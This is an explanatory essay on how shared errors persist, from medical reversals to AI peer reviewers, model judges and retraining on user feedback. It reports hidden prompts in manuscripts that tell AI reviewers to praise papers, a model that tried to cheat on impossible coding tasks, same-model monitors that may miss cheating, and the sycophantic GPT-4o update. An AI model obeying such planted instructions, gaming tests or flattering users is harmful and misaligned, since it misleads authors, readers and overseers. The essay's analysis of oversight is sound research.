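Some researchers have tried to exploit reviewers who rely on AI by hiding instructions to AI models in their manuscripts, a practice *Nikkei Asia* reported in July 2025. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines 18 such manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv. Some of the instructions asked only for a positive review, while others set out a detailed framework for evaluating the paper.

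The paper rejects the defence that the instructions were traps for reviewers who used AI against the rules, because the instructions consistently favoured the authors who included them. An author setting a trap could have requested an odd but harmless phrase instead. The paper allows that motives probably varied, from naive copying to deliberate manipulation.

If an instruction worked, the reviewer would lose nothing. It would harm readers and authors whose better papers were rejected, and they would never see the review. Elsevier bans AI in peer review, while Springer Nature allows limited use if reviewers disclose it. Under a ban, a reviewer who discovered the trick would have to admit breaking the rules to report it.

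The authors were caught because they left the instructions in public documents. According to the paper, they could have used the instructions only during review and removed them before publication. The manuscripts that were found may therefore come from the less careful authors.

### Paying people to report flaws

A reward programme, like those software companies set up after the internet worms, gives people a financial incentive to report a flaw to the company responsible.

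Suppose someone finds a flaw in an AI model that she could exploit for 40,000, with a 20% chance of being caught, gaining nothing and losing 100,000. Exploiting it is worth 12,000 on average (0.8 × 40,000 − 0.2 × 100,000), so even a dishonest finder would do better to report it for a reward above 12,000. If the model had ten times as many users and the gain rose to 400,000, the reward would have to exceed 300,000, which is 25 times as much. Rewards for a widely shared model therefore have to grow faster than its number of users, unless having more victims also makes the exploiter easier to catch.

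Rewards for reporting flaws may matter more for honest people, because someone who would never exploit a flaw has no financial reason to spend weeks looking for one without a reward. Paying only the first person to report a flaw also gives her a reason to report it quickly.

But the company decides which flaws it will pay for. It has good reason to pay for flaws that lose it money or customers, and much less reason to pay for a bias that harms other people instead. Whoever finds a flaw also has to prove it. In Go, winning a game is enough, but someone who suspects that a credit model overcharges freelancers needs repayment records that only lenders have.

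### Biases that nobody can profit from

People looking for flaws to exploit miss diffuse biases, which harm everyone a little and give nobody a way to profit. Suppose a medical model recommends one free exercise for back pain when another works slightly better, so treatment fails for 11% of patients instead of 10%. No fraudster can profit from the extra failures, and no company sells the better exercise. Patients who don't recover are likely to blame their backs rather than the recommendation.

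Other biases benefit people who make no effort to exploit them. If chatbots steer small investors towards the best-known technology companies, those companies' shareholders gain a little and have no reason to complain, and there is no attack to detect.

A health service could offer a reward for evidence that the exercise advice was wrong. But detecting such a small difference takes a trial with tens of thousands of patients. The reward would have to cover the cost of the trial, and enough doctors would have to be willing to depart from the model's advice.

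## How long medicine and science have taken to drop shared errors

Medicine and science have ways of finding errors that nobody profits from exposing. Doctors run trials, scientists repeat one another's experiments, and reviewers criticise papers before publication. Doctors and scientists were using these methods on shared errors long before AI, so the record is some guide to how the methods will work on errors that come from a shared AI model.

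### Three errors that doctors shared

After a heart attack, some patients' hearts produce frequent extra beats, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, from two Japanese heart societies, they had no verified evidence that the drugs prevented sudden deaths.

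The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing in 1987 whether suppressing abnormal heart rhythms with drugs reduced deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that 755 patients took encainide or flecainide and 743 took a placebo. The organisers stopped this part of the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months, because those on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to dangerous heart rhythms.

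Quick feedback misled doctors who prescribed these drugs, because the extra beats did become rarer. The deaths were much harder to notice. Suppose 3.5% of untreated patients and 8.75% of treated patients die within ten months. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect 0.7 deaths without the drug and 1.75 with it, and could easily blame heart disease in either case. Asking a colleague wouldn't have helped, since the colleague had learned the same theory and seen extra beats disappear too.

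Hormone therapy took longer to correct. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) recount in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* that in the 1940s doctors began giving hormones to women after menopause to delay the effects of ageing. In the 1970s, studies linked oestrogen taken alone to cancer of the womb lining. Doctors responded by adding progesterone, and by the 1990s hormones were among the most widely prescribed drugs. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, then compared hormones with a placebo. It stopped testing the combined treatment in 2002 because the harms outweighed the benefits, and its investigators later advised against using hormones to prevent chronic disease.

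That was about sixty years after doctors started prescribing the hormones. The 1970s fix may have prolonged the error, because it dealt with one harm without testing the general belief that hormones kept older women healthy.

For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Drugs that reduced acid seemed to confirm this theory because they helped ulcers heal, even though the ulcers often returned. In the early 1980s, two Australian doctors, the pathologist Robin Warren and the trainee Barry Marshall, found that most ulcer patients carried a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*. Many specialists doubted that bacteria could thrive in stomach acid. Trials later showed that ulcers came back much less often after antibiotics had killed the bacteria, and in 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for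 infected patients.

A correction can go too far. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that after CAST, guidelines extended the warning to related drugs and to heart conditions the trial had not studied. If that is right, cardiologists replaced one shared belief that lacked evidence with another, though the new one erred towards caution.

### How often trials overturn established practice

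These three cases are famous, so they may not be typical. Researchers have looked for others by reading through leading medical journals. Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, reviewed ten years of one journal and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. In 146, the practice did no better than a lesser treatment, a result the researchers call a medical reversal. Another 138 confirmed the practice, and 79 were inconclusive. Herrera-Perez and colleagues searched three journals and found 396 reversals. A similar search of cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found 64.

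How common reversals seem depends on what one divides by.

| Journals searched | Reversals | Share of all original articles | Share of randomised trials | Share of tests of established practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general journal, 2001–2010 | 146 | 7% | Not reported | 40% |
| Three general journals, 2003–2017 | 396 | 6% | 13% | 24% |
| Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 64 | 1% | 4% | 13% |

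The last column is the most useful, since a trial of a new drug can't reverse an old practice. But that column doesn't give the share of established practices that are wrong. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices and 100 don't work. If researchers test 50 that they already doubt, they might find that 20 don't work. The reversal rate would be 40%, although only 10% of all practices are wrong, and 80 useless practices would remain in use. Journals may also prefer surprising results, which would raise the rate further.

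The counts also don't show how long each error lasted or how certain each reversal is. Herrera-Perez and colleagues checked the 396 reversals against systematic reviews, which combine the results of several studies. The reviews confirmed 209 reversals and were inconclusive on 109. The other 78 had no review.

The search also gives some evidence on who pays to find shared errors. Industry alone funded 9% of the trials behind the 396 reversals, and 64% had no industry funding. By comparison, industry funded 35–49% of the trials on a large public register between 2006 and 2014. The comparison is loose because many of the registered trials tested new products. But a company has little reason to test a treatment that already sells, and the search results are consistent with that.

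Herrera-Perez and colleagues say that doctors abandon refuted practices slowly and with resistance. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014), in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, warn that committed supporters of a practice may misinterpret or distort the evidence against it. Many practices also have little evidence behind them. *The reversal of cardiology practices* reported that only 11% of the recommendations in the main American heart guidelines rested on the strongest grade of evidence, and 48% on the weakest, which is largely expert opinion.

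### What scientists do after a finding fails

In science, the nearest equivalent of a trial of an established practice is a replication, in which researchers repeat an experiment to see whether they get the same result. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology experiments, and Times of San Diego reports that 39 replicated. *Pandora's Box* reports that in similar projects, 61% of 18 economics studies and 62% of 21 studies from *Nature* and *Science* replicated. Experts who were asked beforehand which results would hold up predicted well. So some people in these fields already had good reason to doubt the findings, but their doubts had not kept the papers out of leading journals.

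Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, tracked citations of the papers from these projects. Papers that failed to replicate had received an average of 16 more citations a year than the others, according to Times Higher Education. The gap did not change after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations mentioned the failure. The researchers suggest in UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis* that reviewers may apply lower standards to results they find interesting.

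A larger study is more encouraging. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) examined 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They estimated that the failure reduced citations by an average of 14% over 14 years, and that the decline grew over time. Both results can be true, because a paper can lose 14% of its citations and still have more than competing papers. If both estimates applied to a paper that would otherwise have received 100 more citations, it would receive 86, and about ten of those would mention that the finding had failed to replicate.

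Citations can also make a weak claim look well supported. In 2009 the neurologist Steven Greenberg mapped the citations used to support a claim about a muscle disease. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports his findings that authors neglected papers that contradicted the claim, papers with no data of their own spread it further, and repeated citation led people to treat a hypothesis as fact.

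In that article, surgeons and researchers found the same pattern in their own field, operations to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Across 51 follow-up studies, authors who believed in the operation cited one another heavily, while a paper questioning whether it worked was cited only twice. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* applies the method to figures for irrigation's share of the world's food and water. The researchers traced thousands of citations back as far as 1966 to see how many chains ended in a document that gave no source or didn't contain the claim.

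Counting the papers in favour of these claims would have misled a reader. If specialists' errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they trained on the same textbooks, then by the variance formula a thousand of their opinions provide about as much information as two independent ones. CAST and the ulcer trials changed doctors' minds because they counted deaths and relapses, which did not depend on what cardiologists or stomach specialists had been taught.

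### Outsiders and successors

The physicist Max Planck suggested that new ideas win because their opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this by examining areas of the life sciences after a leading researcher died early. The researcher's collaborators published less in the area, and people who had never worked with the researcher published more. An earlier version of the paper put the increase at 8.6% on average.

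The newcomers' papers drew on different literature and were more likely than usual to become highly cited. Many came from scientists who had not worked in the area before. So these outsiders could have contributed earlier, but Azoulay and colleagues think intellectual, social and financial barriers kept them out. Newcomers entered only where the remaining scientists were less hostile to outside ideas.

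This is evidence that dominant scientists hold back alternatives, but not that those scientists were wrong. The effect is also modest, and relying on it means waiting for people to die or retire. Warren and Marshall are a similar case, since neither was an established ulcer specialist.

The record gives some grounds for optimism. All three medical errors ended, and the decisive evidence sometimes came quickly once someone looked, as with CAST, which took about two years. Prasad and colleagues' 138 confirmations also show that many established practices survive a fair test. But doctors had used hormones for sixty years before the decisive trial, and the delay harmed patients. The record also includes only the errors people found. If some shared errors have lasted a century without a test, they are missing from every count above, which makes the record look better than it is.

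For a shared AI model, the delay matters more than the eventual correction. A model can reach most hospitals within a few years. If its mistakes took as long to correct as the errors in this section did, several later models could have been trained on records that contained those mistakes. The delay will depend partly on whether people who use AI still disagree with one another.

### Whether AI makes reviewers more alike

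Journals and conferences ask several peer reviewers to criticise the same paper so that each can notice what the others miss. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used a language model to list the separate problems each review raised and match them across reviews. It measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of problems they shared by the number in the shorter list. If one review raised eight problems, another raised five and they had one in common, the overlap was 20%.

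At ICLR, a leading AI conference, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. It also rose in the latest rounds of two other AI conferences and at several journals. The reviews were no shorter, but three reviews of a paper together raised 19.0 different problems, down from 19.9. The third review added 5.46 new problems, about a tenth fewer than the 6.12 it added a year before, so a third reviewer is still well worth having.

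To test whether AI was involved, Gusev used a detector to flag reviews that AI had probably written or edited. Two flagged reviews of a paper overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper at ICLR in 2026–2027, and 5.4 points more across five journal sources. Because the comparison is between reviews of the same paper, the gap can't come from AI users getting papers with more obvious faults. Similar phrasing explains little of the gap, since having a model rewrite older human reviews raised their overlap by less than one point.

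But flagged reviews account for only part of the rise, since overlap between unflagged reviews also went up, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some reviewers may have taken ideas from AI and written them up in their own words. Gusev doesn't claim to have shown that AI caused the change. Reviewers who use AI may differ from those who don't, and the detector also flags about 40% of human reviews that a model has only polished. Repeating the matching with other models gave the same direction for every comparison, though the models could share a mistake.

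Overlap between reviewers isn't always bad, since both may have found the same fatal flaw. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined quality as well as similarity. In the study, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, some written by the papers' original reviewers and some by AI. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human had raised, and 82% of these were correct.

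The AI reviewers came from three companies, yet they agreed with one another much more than people did. When the researchers paired each criticism from one reviewer with each from another, 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3% for two humans. The gap is partly due to length, because the AI reviews averaged about four criticisms and the human ones about nine. If two reviews share three criticisms, 3 of 16 pairs match (19%) when each review has four criticisms, but only 3 of 81 (4%) when each has nine. Even so, AI reviewers must have shared most of their criticisms to reach 21%, whereas only about a quarter of one human reviewer's criticisms appeared in another's review.

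An AI reviewer and a human reviewer matched 5% of the time, barely more often than two humans did. Replacing one of three human reviewers with an AI would therefore lose little variety, but replacing all three would lose a lot. The same might happen if three human reviewers each took their main points from a chatbot.

The scientists' most common complaint was that AI reviewers didn't know what a field accepts as normal. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for others to reproduce its analysis, and the expert replied that physicists at CERN keep such information internally. The expert may well be right, but the people judging these criticisms came from the fields concerned, and heart specialists in the 1980s would also have said that suppressing extra heartbeats was normal practice. An AI reviewer that ignores a field's conventions could sometimes serve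 as an outsider, as long as someone takes its objections seriously.

AI reviewers also give similar scores. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as written by AI. Scores from different AI reviewers correlated at 0.49 with one another but at only 0.15 with human scores. Human scores were better than AI scores at predicting which papers the conference accepted. That is weak evidence that the human scores were more accurate, since the conference's decisions relied on reviewers' opinions.

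Authors can exploit this agreement. When Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite papers using their AI reviews, the AI reviewers' average score rose by 0.45 points without any new science. The rewritten papers were also 6.5% more similar to one another. If authors and reviewers both use AI this way, papers and their reviews could both become more alike.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that AI reviewers complained more often than human reviewers that papers compared their method with too few alternatives, while human reviewers complained more often about computing costs. Authors who learn what reviewers want might add more comparisons and give less thought to computing costs, which could gradually affect what scientists work on.

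### What a randomised experiment could and could not detect

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI does no great harm to peer review. At ICML 2026, another large AI conference, organisers randomly assigned some papers and reviewers either to a policy that banned AI or to one that allowed it for understanding papers and polishing text. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under one policy and 26.5% under the other, and average scores differed by 0.01.

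However, the experiment compared two policies, and many reviewers didn't follow them. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted at least one use that it prohibited. A detector classed 52% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37% under the looser policy. Even if AI involvement raised a review's score by 0.1 points, the policies' average scores would differ by only about 0.015 points, because the share of human-written reviews differed by only 15 percentage points.

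Average scores can also stay the same while reviews become more alike. Suppose three reviewers together used to raise six different problems and now raise four, and the papers' scores don't change. The acceptance rate will be the same, but a flaw that only one reviewer would have noticed may now get through.

### Which of the old corrections still work

Randomised trials should keep exposing errors, because a model's output can't change how many patients die in a trial. But a trial starts only when someone doubts the practice enough to pay for one, and fewer people may have that doubt if doctors, funders and reviewers all consult similar models. Doctors also have to hear about the result. Citations suggest that a refuted claim can remain far more visible than its refutation, so a model trained on the literature might keep repeating the claim.

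Outsiders could use AI to learn the basics of a field quickly, but they would still have to get past reviewers. Marshall and Warren needed specialists to take an unlikely idea seriously, and if one sceptic rejected it, they could try another. If reviewers at every journal asked similar models what was wrong with an idea, a newcomer would be more likely to meet the same objection each time. That would be useful if the objection were correct but a serious obstacle if it were wrong.

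The benefits of turnover are the most doubtful. Replacing an old model resembles a change of generation, but the new model may have learned from much the same papers and from its predecessors' reviews of them. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that training AI reviewers on AI-written reviews narrowed the range of their ratings and made their comments more alike. The experiment covered only two rounds of training with one family of models, and the paper says collapse is not inevitable.

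Researchers could use Azoulay and colleagues' method to measure whether turnover among scientists still helps. They could compare areas whose leading scientists died before chatbots became common with areas whose leading scientists died afterwards. If newcomers to the later group drew on the same literature as the people they replaced, turnover would no longer be bringing in independent ideas.

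## AI models as judges of other AI models

Scientists who use AI to review a paper can still read the paper themselves. AI developers often leave the whole check to a model judge, an AI model that grades or checks another model's output, mainly because of volume and cost. In an experiment in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), 39 models each answered 8,707 questions, about 340,000 answers in total. A person who spent a minute on each answer would need nearly three working years.

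Developers also expect models to do work that people can no longer check. Researchers call the problem of supervising such models scalable oversight. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) treats it as one of two pressing questions for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

### How a shared mistake gets approved

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. An independent judge approves all the right answers and catches 80% of the wrong ones, so 20 of the 920 answers it approves, or 2.2%, are wrong. A second judge also approves all the right answers, but it would have made 50 of the same mistakes itself. It approves those 50 and catches 80% of the other 50, so 60 of the 960 answers it approves, or 6.3%, are wrong.

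The second judge still helps, since 10% of the answers were wrong before any checking. But it catches only 40% of the mistakes, and adding more judges with the same blind spot barely improves on that. The table shows how many mistakes remain if one rejection is enough to discard an answer.

| Number of judges | Mistakes left if the judges are independent | Mistakes left if they all share the same 50 |
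|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 4 | 52 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 50.4 |

With three similar judges, all three approve about 50 wrong answers. A user would reasonably trust these answers more than unchecked ones. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that such a shared failure looks exactly like successful confirmation, so the people monitoring the system are not alerted.

### Judges that favour similar models

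Goel and colleagues measured similarity in a way that allows for the models' accuracy. Their measure, called CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. For questions with m options, it is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. With four options, chance agreement is 81% for two models that are right 90% of the time, and 33% for two that are right half the time. If both pairs actually agree on 90% of questions, κ is 0.46 for the accurate pair and 0.85 for the other. A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated ones would. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it compares the probabilities that the models give to every option, not only their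 top choices.

Goel and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of the 8,707 questions to measure the models' similarity and accuracy. Nine AI judges then marked the models' answers to open-ended versions right or wrong, without an answer key. One judge, the largest Qwen2.5 model, marked 71% of a small Qwen2.5 model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice versions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

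Across nine judges, the correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because capable judges tend to resemble capable models. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was still statistically significant for every judge. Preventing models from grading themselves is therefore not enough to remove this bias.

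They also studied weak-to-strong generalization, in which a small model that has already learned a task labels examples and a larger model learns from those labels. On average, the larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing their small supervisors' 79.2%. The larger models gained most when their mistakes had differed most from their supervisor's before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. This makes sense if the larger model partly learns things that only the supervisor got right, which it can't do if both make the same mistakes.

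Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. If it continues, models will share more mistakes just as those mistakes become too subtle for people to find.

These results are correlations. Nobody has yet tested whether a model's score falls when it is made less similar to its judge but its abilities stay the same. CAPA also assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, and Jo and colleagues showed that this assumption can overstate how far models' agreement exceeds chance.

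### What other tests have found

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) instead measured similarity by comparing the meaning of models' written solutions. They too found that the more a checker resembled the model it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. Checking helped most when the answers came from another model family and least when a model checked its own. But stronger models were better at checking other families, so greater ability helps oversight somewhat even if models' mistakes become more alike.

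*Verification Mirage* (2026) had models judge answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model wrote each answer. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. The analysis controlled for how lenient each model was overall and how easy its errors were to miss.

Combining AI judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Together, the nine gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%.

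Kohli's equivalent figure for human annotators on the same questions was 5.8 independent votes, so people's errors were less alike than the models'. But the answer key was the majority view of 100 annotators, so a bias that most people share would not count as an error.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found less overlap, with ten judges providing about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Even so, in up to 28% of their comparisons between AI systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families did not make errors independent when all the judges used the same prompt. Stronger judges were less biased, but even the strongest changed their verdicts 12–15% of the time when two answers swapped places, compared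 with 32% for the weakest.

Judges of a different kind may still share the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models built to make decisions, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's self-description, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not. Averaging several model judges would not remove that bias.

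*SecRespond* (2026) tested how well AI agents respond to computer break-ins, using judges from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. No judge clearly favoured its own family. A security expert graded a sample without seeing the judges' scores and came within one point of them on 98% of the criteria. The judges were slightly stricter than the expert. They worked from a detailed marking scheme, which probably left less room for their own biases.

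*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that models can agree because test questions leaked into their training data. Two models that have memorised the same answers will agree on the test but may disagree on new questions.

### When a similar judge can still help

A judge needs to differ from the model it checks only on the cases that matter. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, ten of them dangerous. One judge would repeat 50 of the harmless mistakes, and another would repeat 20 mistakes, including all ten dangerous ones. Someone choosing the judge least similar to the model overall would pick the second, but only the first could catch any of the dangerous mistakes.

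Even a copy of a model can catch some of that model's mistakes. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), a checker can compare several attempts at a task and investigate where they disagree. It can also concentrate on one claim, look up a source, redo a calculation or follow a human-written checklist. A source can be an independent signal even if the checker shares every bias with the model it is checking. But comparing attempts won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

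*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared review by the same model with review by a different one, using 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by fresh sessions of Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the difference may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. A cheaper model from Google did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The study has a single author and has not been peer reviewed, and the planted errors may differ from those Claude would make itself.

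### AI systems that repair other AI systems

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the best evidence that AI can find and fix faults. For each of ten alignment failures, such as deception, flattery and social bias, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods to reduce that failure in a small open model. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions.

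The best-scoring methods also improved results on a separate benchmark for all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers measured how much each method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. A rise from 40% to 85%, for example, would close 75% of the gap. Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, reports that its agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and that human researchers closed 20%.

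Chen and colleagues don't treat the human and agent results as directly comparable. Their 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Part of the agents' advantage is that they cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

The choice of failures limits what the study shows about shared biases. Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers had already studied widely and that a deployed model might plausibly show. They picked models that scored between 5% and 90% on every safety benchmark for a failure, so that the agents had something to improve. The test for social bias included how a model describes men and women in reference letters. Researchers already knew about this kind of bias and how to measure it. If a model had a bias that no benchmark covered,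 such as one against freelancers, the agents would have had nothing to work on. Chen and colleagues list unknown failures among the main obstacles to their approach.

Claude models also did much of the measuring. Some benchmarks scored answers with fixed rules, while others used model judges. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and graded the conversations. Claude Opus 4.8 approved the agents' code and looked for cheating, flagging 39 of 1,601 methods. Most of these were reruns of an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Since the monitor and the agents were the same model, it may have missed some cheating.

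The study had some safeguards against shared mistakes. People inspected about 25 questions and 25 answers from each benchmark before using it, the operating system blocked the agents from accessing the separate benchmark, and the models under repair came from other developers. But the test for side effects could detect only large losses. The repaired models passed it in all ten cases, even though they got worse at following instructions each time, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of the cases.

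In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built another agent that reduced flattery, political bias and harmful compliance. Neither project settles whether AI could safely take over research whose results are hard to measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that training on human approval removes only the errors reviewers notice. They also worry about how people will combine the results of many studies by similar agents.

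Suppose ten studies conclude that a new model is safe, and each had a 30% chance of concluding this about an unsafe one. If the studies were independent, the chance of all ten being wrong about an unsafe model would be about six in a million. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every study conclude that the model is safe. Then the chance that every study is wrong about an unsafe model is at least 5%, however many more the agents produce using that theory.

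### Checks that do not depend on a model

Some checks give results that don't depend on any model's opinion. A computer can run a program and see whether it produces the right output. A proof checker, a program that applies fixed logical rules, can test every step of a formal proof. A laboratory can measure whether a new material conducts electricity. Checking a completed Sudoku takes only a few simple rules, even if solving it was hard. Lu and colleagues found that model judges also help more with logic and mathematics than with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

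Someone still has to decide what to check. Suppose a shop wants to give a discount on orders of 100 or more, but a model writes code that gives it only on orders above 100. If the model also writes the tests from the same misreading, the code will pass them. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the question someone wanted to answer. A material may pass a conductivity test and still be too brittle to use.

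The model being checked must also be unable to change the check. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Tests would be harder to cheat if a person wrote them and stored them where the model couldn't edit them.

Many judgments, such as whether a reference letter is fair, have no automated test. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to measure judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. In the earlier example, a person who checked 200 approved answers would expect to find about 4 mistakes if the judge was independent and about 12 if it shared half of the model's errors. The checkers would have to decide each case before seeing the model's answer, and the method works only for questions that people can still answer themselves.

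## Does retraining remove shared biases or fix them in place?

Developers also train later versions of a model on deployment feedback (users' ratings, complaints and records of use) and on new text from the web. Both come from outside the company, so they could provide an independent check on the model's biases. But users like some biases, and models now write much of the web's new text.

### From a complaint to a corrected model

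OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company starts with a base model that has learned to predict text, then trains it on good answers written by people or existing models. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it.

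When a user tires of a chatbot that calls every business plan brilliant and clicks the thumbs-down button, the click doesn't record what was wrong. It may enter a reward signal with millions of other clicks and shift the next version slightly, without anyone working out the cause. If many people make the same complaint, staff may investigate. They can add a sentence to the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) within hours, or return everyone to an earlier version in about a day. They can also change the training data or the reward signals, which deals with the cause but reaches users only with a later model.

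All this depends on users noticing the bias and disliking it. They notice odd phrases and gushing praise, but not slightly worse medical advice. A freelancer who pays too much for a loan never uses the credit model, so she can't give feedback on it.

Milder flattery is even harder to correct, because people tend to prefer it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In an experiment, 800 people then discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Those who used the flattering one came away 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends than those who used the other. Yet they rated its answers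 9% higher and were more willing to use it again.

### The flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of each user, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

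A hypothetical example shows how a change of weights can do this. Suppose a blunt, accurate answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' clicks, while a flattering, less accurate one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If clicks make up 20% of the total, the blunt answer wins by 0.88 to 0.74. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.70. The flattering answer wins whenever clicks make up more than 37.5% of the total, even if nobody means to reward flattery.

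OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. A small number of users tried the new version, and their clicks and usage suggested that they liked it. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. The company had an independent signal and gave it less weight than the users' approval, which had helped cause the problem.

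OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering people, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

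The shared model helped make this correction fast. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and one reversal could reach everyone who had received the update. The correction was also easy because the flattery was extreme enough for people to notice within days, and a better version was ready to go back to. But users in the small test had liked the same model, so a slightly weaker form of the bias might have stayed.

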